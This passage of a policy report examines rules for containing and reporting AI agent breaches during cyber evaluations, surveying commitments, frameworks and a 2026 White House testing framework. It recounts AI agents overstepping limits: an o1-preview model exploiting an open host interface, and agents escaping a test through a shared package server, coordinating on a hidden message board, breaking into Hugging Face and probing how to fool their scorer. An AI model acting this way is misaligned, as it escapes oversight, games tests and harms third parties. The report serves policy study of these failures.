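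The Associated Press story *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (PBS, 2023) pointed out that the commitments didn't settle who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) identified one possible sanction, because the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. That would be of little use against a company that had never promised anything about test breaches. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) kept the same cyber, tool-use and self-replication items.

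The omission is understandable. Earlier that year the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, had tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources, and found it ineffective at this. In the best-known episode, the model, with help from the researchers, got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve an "are you a robot" puzzle by claiming to have poor eyesight. It was reasonable to worry more about what such a model might tell a criminal than about whether it would break out of the test.

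The next set of promises applied earlier in a model's development. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them.

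They also agreed to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". A company could read that as covering the danger of the test itself. But the full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has no clause on sandboxes or incident reporting. It uses "breach" to mean that a model crosses a risk threshold, not that it enters somebody's computer. Companies must be open about how they carry out the commitments unless openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Even then, they should give the details to trusted parties such as their home governments. A government might have learned of a breach during testing this way, but only if the company thought the breach was relevant to its commitments.

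Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, came closer to addressing the problem when quoted in the UK government announcement. He wanted laboratories and countries to share their experience widely so that they wouldn't repeat one another's mistakes. TWA's pilots needed that kind of sharing from United in 1974. The AI companies had agreed only "to work toward information sharing".

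### Governments as testers

The UK set up its AI Safety Institute, now UK AISI, in November 2023, around the time of a summit at Bletchley Park where leading developers supported government testing of new models before release. The institute had no legal power to demand a model, so it depended on the developers' cooperation. The United States created its own institute at NIST. In late 2024 the two institutes published joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and both tests covered hacking ability.

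The American institute had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It would receive major new models before and after their release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It would also work with the companies on research into measuring and reducing risks, and collaborate with the British institute on suggestions to the companies for making the models safer. The announcement doesn't mention containment or incidents. The agreements may well have covered the secure handling of models, since a developer would be unlikely to hand over an unreleased model without such terms, but other testers can't use terms that only the parties know.

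By 2026 the American institute had become CAISI, and on 5 May it signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that it had also renegotiated the two earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Developers may give CAISI models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Testing such models depends more on the sandbox to contain them, so public terms on who is responsible for the sandbox would have been more useful in 2026 than in 2024.

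In August 2025 UK AISI published some practical help with containment, a sandboxing toolkit for Inspect, its free software for running evaluations. The toolkit deals separately with which tools the model can call, how well the sandbox is isolated from the machine that hosts it, and which networks it can reach, so an evaluator can choose a suitable level of isolation for each task. Birch could have used it to build a better sandbox, but the toolkit does not include a plan for what to do after a breach.

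### What companies promised in their own frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks before the Seoul summit and have revised them several times since. The emergency and notification clauses in the 2025 versions are poorly suited to a breach during testing.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came closest to covering a breach during testing. Anthropic promised to prepare and practise internal procedures for incidents. Its examples were a pause in training when a model reaches a capability threshold, a security incident involving model weights, and a severe jailbreak (a way of talking a model out of its safeguards) or vulnerability in a deployed model. Because these were only examples, Anthropic could also have rehearsed a test breach under the existing policy. It also promised to notify the US government if a model needed more than its standard protections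 at the time. This promise depended on the model's capabilities, so it did not require Anthropic to notify the government if a less capable model broke into a server.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 treated cybersecurity as one of three risks to track. A model with "High" capability needed safeguards before release, while a model with "Critical" capability also needed them during development. The rule for Critical models could therefore apply to tests of unreleased models. However, OpenAI relies partly on tests to find out whether a model is Critical, so a model could break out of the evaluation meant to show how much containment it needed.

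Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also set critical capability levels, including one for help with cyberattacks. The company aimed to inform governments if a model reached one of them and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. The theft of a booking firm's customer list would probably not meet those conditions.

Companies sometimes published what had gone wrong in a test. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview with a system card, a document that describes a model's testing. It included an episode from a capture-the-flag exercise in which a bug had kept the target machine from starting. The model scanned the test network to learn why and found a control interface for the host machine that a misconfiguration had left open. It used the interface to start a new copy of the target with a command that printed the flag.

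The model never left OpenAI's test infrastructure, so this was at most a near miss. OpenAI called the behaviour benign troubleshooting, but added that it showed elements of power-seeking, since the model had gained more access than it was given and used it to reach its goal. Other evaluators could use the account to check their own machines for the same open interface. But OpenAI published it in a release document, and it seems unlikely that any of the company's public commitments required it to do so.

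For sharing between competitors, the main channel was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Its members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The slides in Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) list what they exchange:

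- vulnerabilities in models, such as jailbreaks
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them
- capabilities of concern, such as advanced hacking ability

Alder could use this channel to warn its rivals that models like its own can now complete a thirty-step network attack. The faulty mirror fits the channel less well, because the flaw was in the test equipment, not the model. The Forum also takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, so warning its members wouldn't bring the case to a regulator.

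### Proposals for reporting and response

Researchers and international bodies were meanwhile working out what an AI incident report should contain and how a developer should respond to an incident. One of the earliest plans was *Deployment Corrections* (2023), by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It describes what a developer can do when checks before release have failed and a model already in use turns out to be dangerous. The developer can restrict particular users, limit how often they can use the model, switch off some of its abilities, forbid certain uses, or withdraw it altogether. The paper also recommends preparing these steps in advance and agreeing them with customers. This is sensible advice for a released model, but nearly all the steps work by cutting off customers, and Alder's model has no customers.

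The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a common reporting framework in February 2025 so that countries could collect comparable reports. Its 29 items, seven of them mandatory, include the harm, the people affected and the AI system involved. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Because the definition includes development, it can cover a test. A separate term, "AI hazard", covers events that could plausibly lead to an incident, which can include near misses. The framework is a template, so each government still has to decide who must fill it in and by when.

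Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim took up those decisions in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). They studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries and identified seven choices that a system's designer has to make, including who reports to whom, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous and what happens after a report arrives. Another is how far a danger must have developed, from hazard to harm, before it qualifies for reporting. Wei and Heim set out when each option might suit AI and did not recommend a single design. That seems right, since a confidential channel for near misses and a compulsory channel for serious harm need different rules.

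Incidents involving agents also raise a problem of evidence. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan noted that existing reports relied largely on public information, which leaves out material such as an agent's reasoning and browsing history. They sorted the possible causes of an incident into faults in the system, such as its training data; features of the situation, such as a malicious instruction on a web page; and errors in the agent's thinking, such as misunderstanding a request. To tell these apart, an investigator needs activity logs, documentation of the system and details of the tools the agent used. The paper called for developers and deployers to keep this material and hand it over on request. In the Dogwood case, the key evidence would be the agent's note about the mirror. Birch holds that note, although it neither developed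 the model nor deployed it to customers.

*AI Incident Response* (2026), which the industry group Coalition for Secure AI wrote for security teams, follows phases familiar from computer security: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident review. "Containment" here means limiting an incident that has already begun. In a cyber evaluation, the barriers have to be in place before the agent starts.

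How the proposals would have handled the breach at Dogwood depends mainly on where each one expects the harm to start.

| Proposal | What sets it in motion | The breach at Dogwood |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2023 | Danger from a model already in use | Outside, because Alder had not released the model |
| OECD, 2025 | Harm from the development, use or malfunction of an AI system | Probably inside, because the theft violates the customers' privacy rights |
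| Wei and Heim, 2025 | Actual or potential harm, depending on the chosen design | Inside, and possibly the near miss of 3 March too |
| Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025 | Harm from the use of an agent | Probably inside, though the paper is mainly about deployed agents |
| Coalition for Secure AI, 2026 | An incident in an organisation's own AI system | Doubtful, because the damage was to an ordinary server belonging to someone else |

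The OECD's definitions could already be read to cover a test breach in 2025, so definitions were not the main obstacle. These proposals could not by themselves create a legal duty to report, an office to receive the reports, or a deadline. California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice later provided some of this for certain incidents.

### The AI Action Plan and the NIST workshop

In a short passage of its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration directed the government to promote AI incident response as part of existing doctrine and best practice in the public and private sectors. NIST was to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that response teams' standards, methods and equipment would account for AI. The stated reason was to minimise the effects on critical services or infrastructure "if systems fail" (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*,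 2026). That wording describes an AI system already in use, such as one helping to run a power grid.

A March 2026 NIST report on monitoring deployed AI found no widely accepted standards for monitoring tools and few ways to share information about incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems*.

More than 400 people took part in NIST's workshop on AI incident management on 14 May 2026. M S Raunak of NIST and Peter Cihon of CAISI opened it by proposing two categories of incident. In the first, somebody attacks an AI system, for example by stealing the model or corrupting its training data. In the second, the "development, use, or malfunction" of an AI system causes harm. Their examples ranged from help with a bioweapon to chatbots that encourage users' delusions. A test breach could fit the second category, but they didn't include one among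 their examples. The closest was reward hacking, which means getting a high score by an unintended route. Raunak and Cihon also suggested that NIST might count only certain harms, such as those to national security and public safety. Dogwood's loss would probably be too small to count under that definition.

Several speakers discussed whether responders needed a new method at all. Kyriakos Lambros of the security firm Zenity thought that the usual cycle of incident response still worked but had a crack in each phase. His abstract in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* gives four:

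- The first signs of trouble may appear in the model's reasoning, where ordinary monitoring doesn't look.
- Responders have to contain an agent by limiting what it is authorised to do.
- Recovery has to produce evidence for whoever oversees the system, as well as a repair.
- Investigators can't reconstruct what happened unless somebody recorded the conditions for reproducing it beforehand.

Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services also saw the planning cycle as unchanged, but with new things to protect and some harder decisions, such as whether to stop an agent halfway through a task. The company's slides, *Incident Response Preparation AI Systems* (2026), add that AI systems create accounts and access keys that never appear in the responders' inventories. If someone misuses one of these, the team may not know what it gives access to or how to revoke it. Both firms sell services in this area, but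 the advice is plausible and mostly cheap to follow. It would also apply to Birch, although the speakers had companies with deployed systems in mind.

The sharper disagreement was over compulsory reporting. Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute compared AI with aviation and computer security, and objected that AI incident records depend too much on second-hand accounts. This is a particular problem for test breaches, because journalists can't report an event that only the tester knows about. In her slides, *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), Turri proposed compulsory reporting to a repository under federal oversight, with officials able to investigate the reports. She also proposed a separate channel that removes names, so that engineers could describe failures without fear of punishment. The first would resemble the NTSB's compulsory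 reports, and the second NASA's confidential ones.

Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, was more cautious. He wanted to keep information sharing, which is continuous and goes in all directions, separate from incident reporting, which is a formal notice to an authority after the event. The Frontier Model Forum slides warn against sharing arrangements that accidentally trigger reporting duties, and against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. The FAA's decision to hand pilots' reports to NASA suggests that the first warning is well founded. The second is weaker, because the nuclear rules show that a short deadline for a first notice needn't shorten the investigation. The Forum also represents companies that would have to report.

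NIST later reported the workshop's findings in Internal Report 8621. Its main conclusion, which MeriTalk quotes, was that response cycles designed for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. Participants warned that an automated attack or a failing agent could move faster than the people responding to it. Tools that monitor networks, machines and user accounts can also miss a hidden instruction in a web page, a change in the model's behaviour or an agent acting without permission, according to ExecutiveGov.

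Incidents are also hard to investigate because an AI system may behave differently under the same conditions. If Birch reran its test, the agent might never look at the mirror, so the original records could be the only evidence. ExecutiveGov reports that participants wanted common formats for documenting incidents, consistent terms for classifying them and better ways to preserve evidence. The records an investigator needs may belong to a model provider, a cloud company or a reseller, so participants wanted contracts to cover evidence as well as notification.

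Keeping the records is also risky. According to MeriTalk, participants pointed out that prompts, outputs and logs of an agent's tool use may contain sensitive information. After the breach at Dogwood, Birch's logs would contain the stolen customer list. Birch would have to keep enough of the logs to show what the agent did, without exposing the customers again during the investigation.

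## The White House testing framework of summer 2026

A week after the NIST workshop, President Trump was due to sign an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models before release. He rejected the text hours before the planned signing on 21 May, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. On 2 June he privately signed a scaled-back version, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives had objected that a longer review period would slow product releases.

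The order, which is public, gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary testing framework. The White House says they met the deadline, but it has not published the framework.

### What the order says

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about cyber defence. A model that finds unknown flaws in software can help a criminal break into a bank or help the bank repair those flaws first. The order therefore provides for early access, first for the government and then for "trusted partners", who can strengthen their defences before everyone else has the model. It doesn't name these partners, though another passage mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of such models.

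For a developer like Alder, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. While its model is still under development, Alder asks the government whether it counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The government measures the model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether the model reaches the threshold, after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA.
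3. If it does, Alder can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. Alder and the government select those partners together.

The Treasury, the NSA and CISA were mainly responsible for setting this up, in consultation with White House officials and NIST. The order never mentions CAISI, so its text doesn't make clear how the new reviews relate to the testing CAISI was already doing under its own agreements with developers.

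The order's only definition of a covered frontier model is a classified threshold. Because the benchmark measures only "advanced cyber capabilities", a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens would apparently not qualify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and also decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. That sounds workable, though another round of checks could take up much of the 30 days.

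In the order, the 30 days of government access come before a model's release to other trusted partners, although press reports usually describe them as the period before public release. If Alder planned to give its model to a group of banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government could have access from 1 September, two months before the public. The 30 days are a maximum, so Alder could offer three days and still be within the terms of the order.

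The order also says that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. According to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, the White House denied on social media that it was conducting any oversight of AI models, and said such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation.

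This clause is narrower than it may look, because it leaves the government's other powers in place. In June the government put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls, effectively taking them off the market. It then worked with the company on the models' security before they returned (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). A developer could reasonably conclude that it needed no licence to release a model and still want to stay on good terms with its reviewers.

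### A finished framework, unpublished

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later a White House official said the framework had been complete by the deadline, but wouldn't say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. The official said the administration didn't have to "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified.

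On 4 August White House staff went over the framework with invited companies. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms attended, according to Forlini. Forlini calls the document the "current draft" and found it unclear whether it was final. An official had confirmed the day before that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Both could be true if officials plan to keep revising it. Officials also told companies to expect a public event about the framework later in August, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

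Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from people who attended the meeting or heard about it and spoke to reporters anonymously. The fullest account is Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

| Subject | In the published order | What officials or unnamed sources told reporters | Not publicly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold for hacking ability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | The threshold, and how officials define those two terms |
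| Government access | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Officials want models as close to release as possible | How long actual reviews take |
| Reviewers | The NSA's director designates covered models | Officials from several agencies, with no single office in charge | Who settles a disagreement |
| Security | Confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements, without details | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access | What the requirements say |
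| Results | Agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | An official declined to say how anyone would report results | The metrics, any pass mark, and what happens after a bad result |
| Declining | No penalty, and no authority for compulsory licensing | No stated consequence | Whether a refusal affects a company's other dealings with the government |

The reported wording of the limit on employees' access doesn't make clear whose employees it means. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reads it as a restriction on the developer's own staff while the government evaluates the model. That would be a significant concession from the companies, because they often use new models internally long before they sell them.

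There may be no pass mark, because the threshold in the order determines only whether a model is capable enough to deserve special handling. A model that scores high receives a designation, and nothing in the order treats that as a failure. The order also gives the agencies no power to hold back a model that alarms them. They could advise Alder to delay or use some other legal power, but the published text doesn't say what they would do.

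Little is public about the results or participants. Herald Business, drawing on Reuters and Axios, reports that an official declined to disclose the metrics or how results would be reported. Neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results or say whether a company took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Customers might therefore never learn that a company had declined a review.

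Critics question how voluntary this is in practice. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls it a "de facto licensing regime" in comments that Nolan quotes. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that is suing to obtain the text, makes a similar argument in its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026). The group points to a Commerce Department directive in June that gave a leading developer ninety minutes to comply and led to the worldwide suspension of its most advanced models. This appears to be the Anthropic episode. The directive shows that the government can act against a released model at short notice, but there is no public evidence that officials have threatened a company for declining a review.

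### Open-weight models

Axios's sources said that the framework excludes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, and states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Nolan's sources gave a similar account. The order doesn't distinguish between open and closed models, so any exemption would come from the unpublished framework.

The exclusion of open models may also be temporary. Officials told companies at the 4 August meeting that they were considering including such models, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), a report for the conservative Daily Signal.

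The exemption for open models is odd because testing before release is more valuable for them than for closed ones. If a review finds something alarming a week after release, a developer can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. However, many leading open models are Chinese, and a voluntary American framework couldn't make Alibaba or DeepSeek submit theirs. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) cites experts who worry that the arrangement could favour Chinese competitors.

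American companies that release open models may not welcome being left out. According to Nolan, some are unsure whether they could submit a model if they wanted to, and some fear that customers will prefer closed products that look "government-approved". That fear seems plausible even if the government never approves anything, since a company could still advertise that it took part.

### Which models the government has reviewed

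The government was examining models before the framework existed. It worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber, according to Forlini. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way.

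The clearest known use since then is OpenAI's. In early September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and called the process "productive", according to CBS News. He didn't say in the statement what the government tested, what it found or whether the NSA's director designated Astra a covered model. Altman also spoke of working closely with the US and British safety institutes, so it is hard to tell how much of the review happened under the new framework rather than OpenAI's older agreement with CAISI.

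### The dispute over secrecy

Part of the case for secrecy is strong. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that a detailed hacking benchmark could help malicious actors evaluate or improve their own systems. If a developer such as Alder knew the exact tasks and threshold, it could also train its model to score just below the threshold and avoid the designation.

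A Semafor columnist defends the wider secrecy, arguing that the science is immature and the government has little worth hiding yet. He compares AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of research and regulation to become safe. He thinks the reviews mainly give the government early notice of what is coming, and that it would want to keep what it learns about cyberattack and defence private anyway. Mitchell reports that defenders of the secrecy have also said the document is still evolving.

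The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wants the framework published. With Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, it led a letter to the president on 9 September from more than two dozen organisations on the left and right. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but objects to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to such powerful technology, with no way for the public to hold anyone accountable. The signatories also say Congress needs to see the framework while it considers AI legislation. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

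The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since the letter allows for some redactions. In Mitchell's report, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, said there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. This seems right, because a criminal would learn very little from a rule about who may enter the test facility or how many days the government has to report a result to the developer. The order divides the material in much the same way, classifying the benchmark and threshold but leaving the framework unclassified.

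The immaturity of the science is a weaker reason for keeping the process secret. Agencies can publish a provisional rule and change it later, as the NRC has done with its reporting rules. The comparison with early aeroplanes also somewhat favours openness, because flying became safer partly through published accident investigations. If officials have settled very little so far, publication might embarrass them, but outside researchers could help fill the gaps.

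Secrecy may also keep companies from taking part. Semafor reports that firms officials didn't brief may stay away because they know too little about the process. The White House official told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three that commented on the draft, but a small developer outside those conversations would still have to volunteer for terms it hadn't read. Campus Technology notes that customers and researchers also can't check whether officials apply the rules consistently. Larger companies could benefit from this uncertainty, whether or not anyone intended it.

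Protect Democracy requested the framework's complete text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public demand federal records. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Commerce and Treasury departments and the White House science office to enforce the request. It also wants the names of the participating companies and the framework's legal authority, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, filed his own request and argued to Mitchell that such final agency decisions are "textbook public records". The government may still claim an exemption for parts of the text.

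On 10 September, CBS News found no sign of when the White House might publish the testing framework, and no published text or announced revision had surfaced by 4 December. A White House statement on 3 December set dates for the separate commitments on controls and audits that companies had signed in September. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* mentions no change to the testing framework.

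### Containment and disclosure

No public part of the framework covers how testers must keep an agent inside a test or whom they must tell if it gets out. The unpublished text may contain detailed rules on both.

The nearest provisions are the order's requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk, which apply when a developer gives the government access to a model. Like the 2023 promise to secure model weights, they seem meant mainly to stop someone from stealing or leaking the model. The reported storage rules and access logs have the same purpose, though they could also help with containment. An agent in a high-security facility probably has fewer routes to the internet. The logs could help an investigator identify which employees were using the model at the time of a breach, but they don't record what an agent did after an employee opened the model.

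Another section of the order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI, including AI agents, to access computers illegally. That is sensible for dealing with criminals, but it is poorly suited to a breach during testing, because the main federal computer crime law generally requires intent and Birch never meant to enter Dogwood's server. The section also doesn't require anyone to report a break-in.

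The order understandably doesn't cover this subject, since Trump signed it before the Hugging Face breach in July. Officials finished the framework after the breach had become public, so if it has the same omission, that is harder to excuse.

The October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA covers containment and reporting. National Law Review describes it as the first government effort to advise designers and deployers on the risks of AI agents. Its lawyers had apparently seen no earlier public guidance of this kind, but their description doesn't show what the confidential framework contains. The guidance is separate from the framework, so a developer can't infer from it what submitting a model would commit them to.

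Government testers need such rules as much as private testers do. In July, models that UK AISI was testing took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to Nolan. If an agent reached Dogwood during an American government review, then Alder, the NSA and CAISI might each expect one of the others to call the company, and no public rule assigns that job.

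## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and its disclosure

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cyber evaluation in which hundreds of its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had trained the models and ran the test on its own machines, so it was in the position of both Alder and Birch, while Hugging Face was in Dogwood's. The test used ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face account, according to which ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in running the evaluation.

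The fullest account is OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hugging Face had published its own reconstruction in late July. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, a post by skybrian on a discussion site, quotes the main figures from that reconstruction.

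### Warning signs from May to July

When OpenAI's agents needed to install software, many of them fetched it through the same internal package server, which ran JFrog's Artifactory and did the same job as Birch's mirror. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note on the server asking for a missing file. Other agents found notes like this and left their own, and the server became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart.

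By 26 May agents were also using the server to reach the internet. On the same day, agents in an unrelated research project used leaked login tokens to write files to Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this contributed to the July intrusion, which came more than six weeks later, but it seems to have been a test breach in its own right.

An internal team at OpenAI saw message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied the technical report. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route into other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

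The agents' traffic knocked the server out on 4 July. The next day responders found that agents had gained administrator rights over it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. The leaders of this response still didn't know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant, though the responders of 27 June had already described it.

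OpenAI reported the flaw in JFrog's software to the company on 6 July, a day after responders found the damage. It was following an established practice in computer security for reporting flaws. OpenAI had no equally established way to report an agent's misbehaviour, even to its own managers, and started adding a protocol for this to its incident plan only after the breach.

### The restart and the intrusion

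Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. The published accounts give different start dates for the incident because they count from different events. All times below are in UTC.

| Date in July | What it marks | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 July, about 21:00 | The earliest agent run in METR's records begins | Wijk and colleagues |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server | OpenAI |
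| 9 July, 02:28 | The earliest agent action that Hugging Face could recover | skybrian |
| 9 July, 08:30 | Agents first run code on a system that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud company | OpenAI |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server first gives up internal information | OpenAI |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents first run a command on a Hugging Face server | OpenAI |

Reports may date the attack to 8 July, when the agents escaped, or to 11 July, when they broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face said the agents were inside its systems for roughly two and a half days, which fits the later date. The agents reached the internet only about three hours after the earliest run in METR's records began, so the repairs of early July had achieved very little.

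The agents gained administrator-level control over several groups of Hugging Face's servers less than 13 hours after the first command on 11 July. They ran code on 41 servers, copied four private code repositories and took some internal data. They also collected passwords and keys for the company's cloud accounts and messaging system. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

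OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which went on public sale the same week with its normal safeguards. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the activity was unethical and stayed out of it, but more than 90 per cent of those active on the board when the attack began joined in.

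Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped suddenly at about 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspected that an outside process had ended their runs but couldn't identify it. The intrusion was already fading when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents, so the interruption may have limited its final size as much as the defences did.

### Why the agents attacked

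In an ExploitGym task, the agent is told about a flaw in a program and has to use it to retrieve a flag. Some of the flaws can't be used this way, which the benchmark's developers hadn't intended. They estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs couldn't be exploited to get the flag. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

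OpenAI had trained the main research model to persist and to work with other agents, and it gave some agents far more computation than its customers can use. In training, agents had sometimes earned a reward by tampering with their surroundings when a task was broken, which made similar behaviour more likely. Weak containment then gave them an opportunity to behave this way, because agents that OpenAI meant to isolate were connected through a shared server with internet access and undiscovered flaws.

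The agents could produce the correct flag for any task within hours of setting up the board, but they had read that the scorer would also check how they obtained it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that check worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI (2026), in its first public statement on 21 July, had instead described an attempt to obtain the test's solutions, and Hugging Face had inferred the same from its logs.

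OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks, so breaking into Hugging Face gained them nothing.

The public explanation was therefore partly wrong for five weeks, and correcting it required the agents' private reasoning. OpenAI's publications of 26 August still differ slightly on the agents' motives. The technical report describes agents looking for solutions, while the shorter post explains that many kept attacking because of the scorer. The difference matters to other testers because hiding the answers would address the first motive but wouldn't have stopped agents that already had the answers.

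### Who noticed the attack

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. Its security system uses an AI model to sort through warnings, and a combination of these pointed to a break-in. The company reported the case to the police and, on 16 July, to the public. It knew that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion, but not which model the agents used or who was running them. The operator had still not been publicly identified when Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) covered the story on 20 July.

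OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents had gone back to attacking its internal systems. A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity there at 12:03 on 19 July, but responders didn't begin stopping the runs until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets. They also solved one of their assigned tasks three minutes before the shutdown began.

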